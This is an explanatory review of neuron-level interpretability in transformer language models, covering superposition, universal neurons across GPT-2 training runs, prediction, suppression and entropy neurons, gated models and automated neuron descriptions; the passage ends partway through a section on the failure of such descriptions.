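# Are neurons the right unit for classifying the parts of a language model?

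## Neurons, directions and what a classification of parts requires

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which attention heads alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. MLPs process each position separately, and their hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron outputs one number per token, called its activation.

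Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what these components compute. One of its oldest methods is to look at what each neuron responds to or does to the output, then group similar neurons into families, such as those that suppress a class of next words. Whether these families describe how the model works depends on whether its computation divides up by neuron. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) said it does not, and called splitting a network into its neurons, heads or layers the naive approach. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, at least for the model they examined, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the company Goodfire. Both answers rest on the arithmetic below.

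### What a neuron computes

At every token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, so the final vector is a sum of everything the layers wrote. For the MLP layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

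where $x$ is the residual stream after normalisation. Each neuron owns one row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The dot product of its row with $x$, plus a bias, gives a pre-activation. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ turns that into the activation. In GPT-2 this is GELU, a smooth cousin of ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The layer then multiplies the neuron's column of $W_{\text{out}}$ by the activation and adds the result to the stream. That column is the neuron's output vector. It stays fixed once training ends, and only the number in front of it varies from token to token. The medium-sized GPT-2 has 98,304 neurons of this kind.

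After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, multiplying a single neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' scores the neuron directly raises or lowers. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to find a neuron that lowers the scores of years, meaning whole numbers between 1700 and 2050. The method doesn't show the effects the neuron has through later layers.

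Llama, OLMo, Gemma and most other recent models use a more complicated neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write out what each one adds to the stream:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)\,\times\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, again a smooth approximation of ReLU (Gemma uses GELU instead), and the activation is the product of the first two factors. A GPT-2 neuron's activation can barely be negative, since GELU never falls below about −0.17. A gated neuron's activation can be large and negative, because the "up" factor can have either sign and any size. With a gate of 3 and an up value of −4, the activation is about −11.4, and the neuron adds a large multiple of its output vector *reversed*. Each gated neuron therefore has two directions, called its poles, and the inputs that trigger one may be unrelated to the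 inputs that trigger the other. Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons for the figures on language models in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026.

The sign is easy to get wrong. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. When the neuron's gate is open, its activations are always negative, so it promotes "John" by adding a negative multiple of its output vector.

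Dividing a neuron's activations into a positive and a negative pole is still a simplification, because each pole mixes two combinations of gate and up signs. SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, to about −0.28, so a nearly closed gate combined with a negative up value yields a small positive activation. Gerstner and Schütze therefore keep all four sign combinations apart. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that closely matches "again". About 68 percent of the time, its gate is open and its up value is negative, so it pushes against "again", most strongly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze saw no pattern when both values were positive. When both are negative, which happens 17 percent of the time, the strongest activations occur where "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once". Ranking only the largest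 positive activations would have missed this pattern. How much it matters depends on how much the model relies on weak activations.

Ablation and attribution both measure that kind of reliance. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, or with its average, and reruns the model. If the output changes a lot, something depended on that activation. Rerunning the model once for each of hundreds of thousands of neurons takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use attribution instead, which estimates every neuron's contribution at once from gradients. The simplest version multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, which gives a linear estimate of the effect of zeroing the activation. This estimate can be badly wrong where the function curves, so a common refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activation.

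### Why the neuron axes are privileged

A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The axes are only some of the infinitely many directions in that space, and it isn't obvious why anyone should look for meaning along them rather than along a direction that mixes fifty neurons.

In the residual stream there is no such reason. Suppose someone multiplies everything that the layers write to the stream by a rotation matrix $O$, and multiplies everything they read from it by the inverse, $O^T$. Every layer then receives the same numbers as before, and the predictions stay the same (details of normalisation aside). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the point with a tiny network that compresses its input to $h = Wx$ and rebuilds it using $W^T$. Putting $OW$ in place of $W$ changes nothing, because

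$$(OW)^T(OW) = W^TO^TOW = W^TW.$$

Real models differ slightly from this, because training can evidently single out axes that the architecture does not. Caples and Neuhaus discuss residual-stream dimensions whose values are far larger than the theory predicts. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier ruled out several causes and suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

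The rotation trick fails inside the MLP because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. Rotating by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back then gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, so a layer that applied its ReLU along the rotated axes would compute a different function. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.

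A privileged basis permits functions to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and Elhage and colleagues state explicitly that they often don't. They trained small networks to represent ten features using five hidden ReLU neurons, and varied how rarely each feature occurred. When features were common, neurons tended to serve one feature each. As features became rarer, more neurons served several, and at some settings the same network contained both kinds. Even in a network this small, an observer who found a few neurons that each served one feature could have inferred little about the others. Elhage and colleagues point out that the experiment is limited because the network has no real use for its hidden ReLU and avoids it where possible. They then trained networks on a task that does need one, computing absolute values using $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and report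 that networks can do this too for more features than they have room to keep separate.

### Superposition, and polysemantic neurons without it

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things and monosemantic if it responds to one. The leading explanation for the polysemantic ones has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and don't firmly commit to any.)

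Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this could work. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is to represent them by three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two vectors is then $-1/2$. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading the stored point back along the three directions gives $(1, -1/2, -1/2)$. A ReLU turns this into $(1, 0, 0)$, which matches the original input exactly. If the first two features occur together at strength 1, the readings are $(1/2, 1/2, -1)$ and the ReLU leaves $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$, so the network recovers the right features at half strength. If all three occur at strength 1, they cancel and the network recovers nothing.

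Whether the scheme helps therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each occurs independently on 5 percent of inputs, only about one in twenty of the inputs that contain any feature contains more than one. The network can then represent an extra feature while making some errors on those inputs. When features are common, the errors outweigh the benefit, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues keep the most important features and drop the rest. Without the ReLU, the stray readings of $-1/2$ would remain, and a purely linear network never gains from superposition.

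If the two dimensions in this example are neurons, both are polysemantic. At most one of the three vectors can be perpendicular to a given axis, so each neuron carries at least two of the features, however the triangle is rotated. A simpler packing puts two features at opposite ends of a single axis. That neuron is polysemantic if it is counted as one unit, but not if its positive and negative directions are counted separately, so reported percentages of polysemantic units can differ because of this choice.

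The inference does not run the other way: a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for superposition. Suppose a network stores two features along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ in the space of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet there are as many dimensions as features, and a rotation separates them completely. (No rotation can do that for three features in two dimensions.) Or suppose the network has to multiply two numbers. One natural way to do it with an MLP uses the identity

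$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$$

and approximates the two squares piece by piece. Some neurons will then fire when $x$ is large and also when $y$ is large. An observer who varied the inputs one at a time might write these off as polysemantic, although the problem has only two variables and each neuron is doing what the algorithm requires. There is also the matter of whose concepts count. Tigges and colleagues note that responses which look unrelated can turn out to share a regularity once the computation they support is better understood.

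Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, and four years later researchers still disagree. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) say in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that there is ample evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, assume that neurons are polysemantic. But Cammarata, who helped find the image-model circuit through which much of the field first learned of superposition, now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it.

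Anyone who accepts superposition has to look for a model's features somewhere other than its neurons, usually by training a second network to extract them. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a network that re-expresses a model's activations in a larger set of units, few of them active at a time, and reconstructs the activations from those units. A transcoder is similar but predicts a component's output from its input, so it can replace an MLP layer. In both cases, the learned features are units of the second network, and each is associated with a direction in the first.

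### Five tests of a unit

Neurons, poles, groups of neurons and learned features are all candidate units to classify. A good unit must do well on several tests at once, because each test is easy to pass alone. For example, an entire MLP layer treated as one unit covers everything and distorts nothing, but there is no useful way to sort it into families.

The first test is coverage, or how much of the model the classified units account for. A classification that covered only twenty of a model's 98,304 neurons would be a poor theory of the model, however clear those twenty were. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* treats coverage as one of two key properties of a good explanation, alongside interpretability. It provides evidence that neurons do worse on both than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) in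 AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet is very different from a modern language model, so the criterion is more likely to apply to language models than the result is. Coverage also depends on what is measured, since a family could include 5 percent of neurons and account for half of the effect on predictions, or include half of the neurons and account for very little of it.

A unit should also have one job, but this is hard to define. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds five criteria in use: the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a concept, a short description fits it, it plays a single causal role, or nobody can split it further. A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The "John" neuron does badly on the first, since password crackers and Gospels have little in common, but it might well meet the fourth. The paper keeps only two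 requirements in its definition. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and breaking it up further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. People can reasonably disagree about whether a unit meets the second requirement, because they choose different levels of detail.

A classification of parts also requires units that have causal effects. A neuron's activation can track a property of the text perfectly even if nothing downstream uses it, and grouping such neurons would not identify parts that affect the model's output. Ablating a neuron tests its effect directly, but several neurons may carry the same information, and then removing any one of them changes little. According to Tigges and colleagues, if neurons failed this requirement, individual neurons would rarely play an identifiable role, and the meaningful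 units would be clusters of neurons, or directions and curved surfaces in activation space.

Recurrence across training runs helps to distinguish a real part from an accident of one run. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting point. For each neuron in one model, they searched the others for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after mixing the neuron activations within each of the other models' layers, using a random matrix that acts roughly as a rotation. If the neuron axes were nothing special, real neurons would match no better than these mixtures, so the difference between the two correlations measures what the axes contribute. A good match does not show that a neuron has only one job. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlations in the data strongly influence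 which features share a direction, so separate runs could well produce the same *polysemantic* neuron.

The last test is faithfulness to the original computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines explanatory faithfulness as how well an explanation fits the model. Neurons have an advantage here, because the layer's output is exactly the sum of their activations times their output vectors, plus the layer's bias. Learned features only approximate that output, and the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million learned features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The neurons' advantage does not extend to their labels. For example, "suppresses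 years" may describe a neuron's strongest activations well but its weaker ones badly.

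## The neuron families that have been found and how much of a model they cover

Most of the neuron families in this debate come from Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of five GPT-2 models. They expected the neurons that recur across training runs, which they call universal neurons, to be the easiest to interpret.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

The main experiment used five copies of GPT-2 medium, labelled a to e, and 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. (Storing the activations for two copies would have taken 36 petabytes, so Gurnee and colleagues kept running sums instead.) If $r_{i,m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ in copy a and its best match in copy $m$, the excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

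$$E_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\bigl(r_{i,m}-r^{\text{mixed}}_{i,m}\bigr)$$

The sum runs over copies b to e. The subtracted term is the neuron's correlation with its best match in the control, which consists of random mixtures of the neurons in copy $m$. If a neuron's best-match correlations average 0.75 across the four copies and 0.2 across their controls, its excess correlation is 0.55.

The subtraction matters because a search through 98,304 candidates will find a passable match for almost anything, and the control searches the same number of candidates. It also discounts properties that show up in every direction. If a whole layer responds to computer code, a neuron that tracks code will match the random mixtures about as well as it matches any real neuron, so its score will be close to zero however high the raw correlation is.

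Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and acknowledge that no cutoff is principled. By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in copy a are universal, or 1.27 percent (the paper gives 1.23). Few neurons meet the cutoff even though it isn't especially high. Even two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance.

The share was 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that universal neurons become scarcer as models grow. Size can't be the only cause, because Pythia-160M has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small (12 layers of 3,072) but the same share as the larger GPT-2 medium. The two small models also differ in training data, in how they encode position and in whether training used dropout, which randomly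 switches off parts of the network. Three models are too few to tell these causes apart.

Neurons with a match in one copy usually had matches in the others. Among universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only about 0.1 on average. Matching neurons tended to be at similar depths.

The share of neurons that count as universal depends on the cutoff. In a later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through, 11.3 percent of neurons counted as universal at a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7 percent at 0.5 and 2.4 percent at 0.6. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16 percent because the study compared copies in pairs without averaging over all of them. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were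 still universal at the next.

Nandan and colleagues also zeroed neurons. They report that zeroing the universal ones changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about one neuron in twenty accounts for nearly all of the MLPs' effect on predictions. That would be remarkable, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the study is small and the universal neurons of the first layer had a disproportionately large effect. Gurnee and colleagues, who worked with similar models, thought that their own selection of neurons left out the vast majority of the network's computation.

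Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights than other neurons in their layers, which suggests that they are useful, because training penalised large weights. Their input bias tends to be large and negative, so they are off unless something specific overcomes it. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive, so the distribution has high skew (a longer tail on one side) and high kurtosis (a lot of the variation comes from extreme values). Other neurons usually have a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, the values for a bell curve.

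Gurnee and colleagues interpret a neuron being off most of the time and occasionally strongly on as a sign of monosemanticity. This is indirect evidence at best, since a neuron that responds to three rare, unrelated things would show the same pattern.

### Families by what activates a neuron

To sort the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no for some property, such as containing a digit or being a plural noun. The score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation $v$ that the label $y$ removes:

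$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens labelled yes. A neuron with an activation of exactly 1 on every comma and 0 everywhere else would score 1 on the comma test. If commas made no difference to it, it would score 0.

The most common family is unigram neurons, which fire approximately if and only if the current token is a particular word or piece of a word. Most of them are in the first two layers. They can distinguish cases that the tokeniser treats as the same, such as "an" as a whole word and "an" at the start of "anagram". Alphabet neurons are a subset that fires most strongly on a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. There are universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

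Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example by firing when that token contains a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of the topic, and cluster in the first three layers. Syntax neurons respond to grammatical properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms, and occur at all depths. The remaining family, semantic or context neurons, responds to a topic, language or type of document. Some fire in medical abstracts, and others on places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Automatic tests are bad at finding these neurons because nobody has a complete list of topics to test for, so Gurnee and colleagues expect that they missed many.

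Several families contain near duplicates that seem redundant. GPT-2 medium, for example, has 105 universal neurons that fire on the marker at the beginning of a text. But few of the apparent duplicates have nearly identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues see as support for two explanations. Each neuron may make different errors, so that several together give a better estimate than one. Or the neurons may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones, in which case they would be polysemantic and the family label would describe only the behaviour they share.

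The position tests follow earlier work on OPT, a series of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so its neurons are exactly zero when they are off. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, could therefore classify neurons just by when they are on. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons stayed at zero on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These dead neurons occur only in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues note that they may respond to something too rare to have appeared in the sample.

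Many of the live neurons in those early layers detect tokens. Voita and colleagues count a neuron as a token detector if at most five tokens account for at least 95 percent of its activations, and if it fires at least 95 percent of the time that each of those tokens appears. The tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather", "Weather" and the same two with a preceding space. The largest model has 5,351 of these detectors, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in its 64 layers of 36,864. Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, and each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not. Other neurons detect sequences of two or three tokens (n-grams) in the same way.

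More than 80 percent of the detectors lower the score of their own trigger. The "weather" neuron, for example, lowers the score of "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow it. Voita and colleagues suggest that this removes information about the current word, which the model no longer needs once it starts predicting the next one.

They found position neurons by measuring the mutual information between a neuron being on and the position of the token. If $f_p$ is the fraction of texts in which the neuron is on at position $p$, and $f$ is its average over all $T$ positions, then

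$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0. One that is always on in the first half of the context and always off in the second scores $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The cutoff for counting a neuron as positional was 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons switch on and off at regular intervals, each shifted relative to the others, and all ten are needed to cover every position. Larger models have no neurons with this pattern and track position more loosely.

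The 350-million-parameter model in the series has no dead neurons, and its early neurons are not selective in the way the other models' are. Unlike the others, it applies normalisation after each block. A design choice this small can apparently affect whether a model has some of these neuron families.

### Families by what a neuron writes

Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three families by the pattern of these effects. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and has little effect on the rest. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, for example all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, raising the logits of one part and lowering those of the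 other. In their example, the neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest.

Variance, skew and kurtosis are enough to tell the three families apart. Suppose a vocabulary has 100 tokens, two of which are years, and a prediction neuron adds 1 to the scores of both years and nothing to the others. The average effect is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so each year lies 7 standard deviations above the average. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of these standardised distances. The two years contribute $2\times 7^4/100\approx 48$, and the other tokens contribute almost nothing. Skew is the average third power, so its sign shows whether the neuron raises or lowers the years' scores.

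| Invented neuron | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: +1 on 2 tokens, 0 on 98 | 0.02 | +6.9 | 48 |
| Suppression: −1 on 2 tokens, 0 on 98 | 0.02 | −6.9 | 48 |
| Partition: +1 on 50 tokens, −1 on 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

High kurtosis therefore picks out neurons that strongly affect a few tokens, the sign of the skew separates prediction neurons from suppression neurons, and high variance identifies partition neurons. Computing these statistics needs no text or human judgement, so the method can cover every neuron in a model. But the statistics don't show whether the few tokens that stand out are related, so a person still has to check.

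These families occur late in the network. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about the halfway point, until suppression neurons abruptly become the more common type near the end. Nearly all the universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of the three families. Gurnee and colleagues saw largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) extended the count to 11 models, including Microsoft's Phi series. Prediction neurons were most common about 85 percent of the way through, and suppression neurons were most common in the final layers of every model.

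Clean families may not always be rare. Lad and colleagues report that in the Phi models, nearly 15 percent of the neurons per layer are prediction neurons and 25 percent are suppression neurons, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia. They don't explain the difference.

Oddly, suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a calibrated estimate. Lad and colleagues tested this idea by training simple classifiers on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several of these neurons did better than every classifier that used only one.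 This fits the idea, but a classifier with more inputs would usually do better anyway.

Another family of neurons acts on attention heads. A head divides a total attention of 1 among the current and earlier tokens and copies information from each in proportion to its share. Heads often put nearly all of their attention on the marker at the beginning of the text. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the vector copied from that marker is about one-nineteenth as long as the average for other tokens, so the marker serves as a place to put attention that isn't needed. If 90 percent of the attention goes there, the head copies only a tenth as much from the other tokens as it would if none did.

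An attention-deactivation neuron writes a vector that makes a particular head attend more to the marker. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons by comparing each neuron's output vector with the direction that triggers this attention. When they removed the contribution of one neuron whose vector matched closely from the input of a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew. Some neurons do the reverse and switch a head on.

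### Entropy and token-frequency neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that affects how certain the model's predictions are. When they forced its activation to higher values, the predictions became less certain, while the correct token kept roughly the same rank. They named it an entropy neuron, after the usual measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Its weights are among the 15 largest in the model, even though training penalizes large weights, but its direct effect on the vocabulary varies less from token to token than any other neuron's. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

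Before the unembedding, the model normalises the residual stream $x$ by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (LayerNorm):

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}$$

Apart from learned scaling factors, the division affects every direction equally. A neuron can therefore shrink all the scores at once by lengthening the residual stream vector, as long as what it adds doesn't favour any tokens. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of them to almost zero. They call these dimensions an effective null space, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into it.

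Suppose three tokens would receive scores of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 percent. If an entropy neuron adds enough in the null space to double the standard deviation, the scores fall to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67, 24 and 9 percent. The order is the same, but the model is much less confident. A vector added at right angles to another must be $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as the original to double its length, which helps to explain why these neurons have such large weights. GPT-2 medium also has a neuron whose output vector points in almost exactly the opposite direction, and raising its activation makes the model more confident.

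Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting a neuron to its average activation and measuring how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed. They then repeated the test while holding the LayerNorm denominator at its original value, which removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. About 80 percent of the effect runs through LayerNorm in GPT-2 small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40 percent does in Pythia and Gemma 2B, so the entropy neuron label fits some models better than others. Dropout may be one reason, since a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than one trained without it.

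In ordinary text, these neurons make the model's predictions less confident. The strongest one in GPT-2 small slightly worsens correct predictions and reduces the penalty when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when a passage repeats and models become very sure of the next token. Holding its activation at its earlier average during a repetition cut the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 percent.

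Token-frequency neurons also regulate confidence, but they do it by changing the scores directly. When a model has little to go on, a sensible guess is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in general, and models do move towards this as they become less certain. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that control how close the predictions are to these base rates. They represented the base rates by a vector $v$ that holds the logarithm of each token's frequency, minus the average. After ablating a neuron, which changes the scores from $l$ to $l'$, they restored only the part that lies along $v$:

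$$\tilde{l}=l'+\frac{(l-l')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

If this repair undoes most of the damage, the neuron was acting mainly by making common tokens more or less likely. GPT-2 small and two Pythia models contain such neurons. One neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens, which moves the predictions towards the base rates because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

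### Which families carry over to gated models

GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2 and OPT all have ungated neurons, unlike most recent models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) made the most direct attempt to repeat the weight-based classification in a gated model, in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. In OLMo-7B they found 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons, 1,000 partition neurons, 2 entropy neurons, and 4 attention-deactivation neurons that were not already in another family. That leaves 349,521 of the model's 352,256 neurons, or more than 99 percent, outside these families.

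This figure depends heavily on cutoffs. Gerstner and Schütze decided in advance to have 1,000 partition neurons, then set the kurtosis threshold at 231, high enough for the families not to overlap. Gurnee and colleagues used a threshold of 10 in one of their analyses of GPT-2's last layers. A lower threshold would have put more of OLMo's neurons into families, though probably with less distinct sets of tokens.

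Prediction and suppression neurons do carry over as a combined family, and they still sit near the end of the network. Telling them apart is harder, because a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs have opposite effects on the same tokens. Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign from the similarity between each neuron's gate and up weights, a method they describe as not very trustworthy, so the split between 1,319 and 410 is only a rough estimate. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counted the same two families in models that run one block of layers several times. In most of these models the neurons sit in the final block, which runs only once, but in one called Ouro they also appear in the repeated block.

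The evidence for entropy neurons in gated models is better, since LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B are both gated. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) also selected entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, among other models, using criteria from Stolfo and colleagues. When a prompt contradicted what a model had learned in training, ablating these neurons was more likely than ablating random sets of neurons to change which of the two the model's answer came from. Rescaling the scores in a Llama model can't change which token ranks first, so if the model always gives its top-ranked answer, some of the effect must come from what these neurons write outside the null space. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found the same mechanism in some learned features, so it isn't unique to neurons.

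The evidence is thinner for the families defined by what activates a neuron. The definition of a dead neuron doesn't transfer directly to models that use SiLU, because its output is almost never exactly zero. Gerstner and Schütze list neurons in an early layer of OLMo-7B that fire on "Thailand", "Italy" or "Massachusetts" and look like token detectors, but they didn't choose these examples systematically. The weights of the "Italy" neuron also involve "Rome", and those of the "Massachusetts" neuron involve "Boston". These neurons seem to add information related to the word, whereas most of OPT's detectors suppress it. Consistent with this, neurons that write the reverse of what they read are mostly in the early layers of GPT-2 but mostly in the later layers of the 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined.

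Gerstner and Schütze also propose classes that cover every neuron, based on how similar the neuron's output vector is to its gate and up weights. About 35 percent of OLMo-7B's neurons are in the conditional enrichment class. These neurons strengthen a direction already present in the residual stream if the gate also detects something else. This class covers far more of the model than the earlier families do, but it describes each neuron in much less detail, without specifying which direction the neuron strengthens or when. Another 55 percent are in a class defined by output vectors that resemble neither the gate nor the up weights.

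## The case that clean families are a minority and the neuron is the wrong unit

Gerstner and Schütze's families leave out more than 99 percent of the neurons in OLMo-7B, and only about 1 to 4 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia recur across training runs. Many researchers take numbers like these as a sign that the neuron is the wrong unit.

People who hold this view argue that a neuron representing one useful thing should reappear when someone trains the same model again, and few neurons do. Such a neuron should also be off most of the time and strongly on when that thing is present, but the pre-activations of most GPT-2 neurons follow something close to a bell curve. Adding up many small, unrelated influences gives this shape, and a random direction through the layer would probably show it too. People and language models have also tried to describe neurons one at a time and failed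 for most of them. Superposition would explain all of this if only a few features matter enough to get their own neuron. The neurons that suppress years would then be real but exceptional, and sorting such neurons into families would not help anyone understand the rest.

### Attempts to describe neurons without selecting them

The largest attempt to describe individual neurons, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the biggest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what each neuron responds to, based on text on which the neuron was active. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on a set of excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

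OpenAI's announcement of the work, published under the same title, reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 percent, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the study by Bau Lab, a university group. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions that would score better, by holding GPT-4's guesses fixed and adjusting the direction to correlate with them. These directions averaged 0.718. The comparison favours the directions, because the search optimised the same score that it reported, while a neuron's direction is fixed. Still, the layer evidently contains directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons.

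Even the highest-scoring descriptions did badly when tested more closely. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 randomly chosen descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. On average the neuron fired on only 64 percent of them. Only 50 percent of the text that did make the neuron fire fitted its description. A neuron that supposedly responds to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

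Huang and colleagues also show how a bad description can get a high score. Each score was based on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to 2000 and 2001. The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five does is about half a percent, so this half-wrong description will nearly always get a perfect score.

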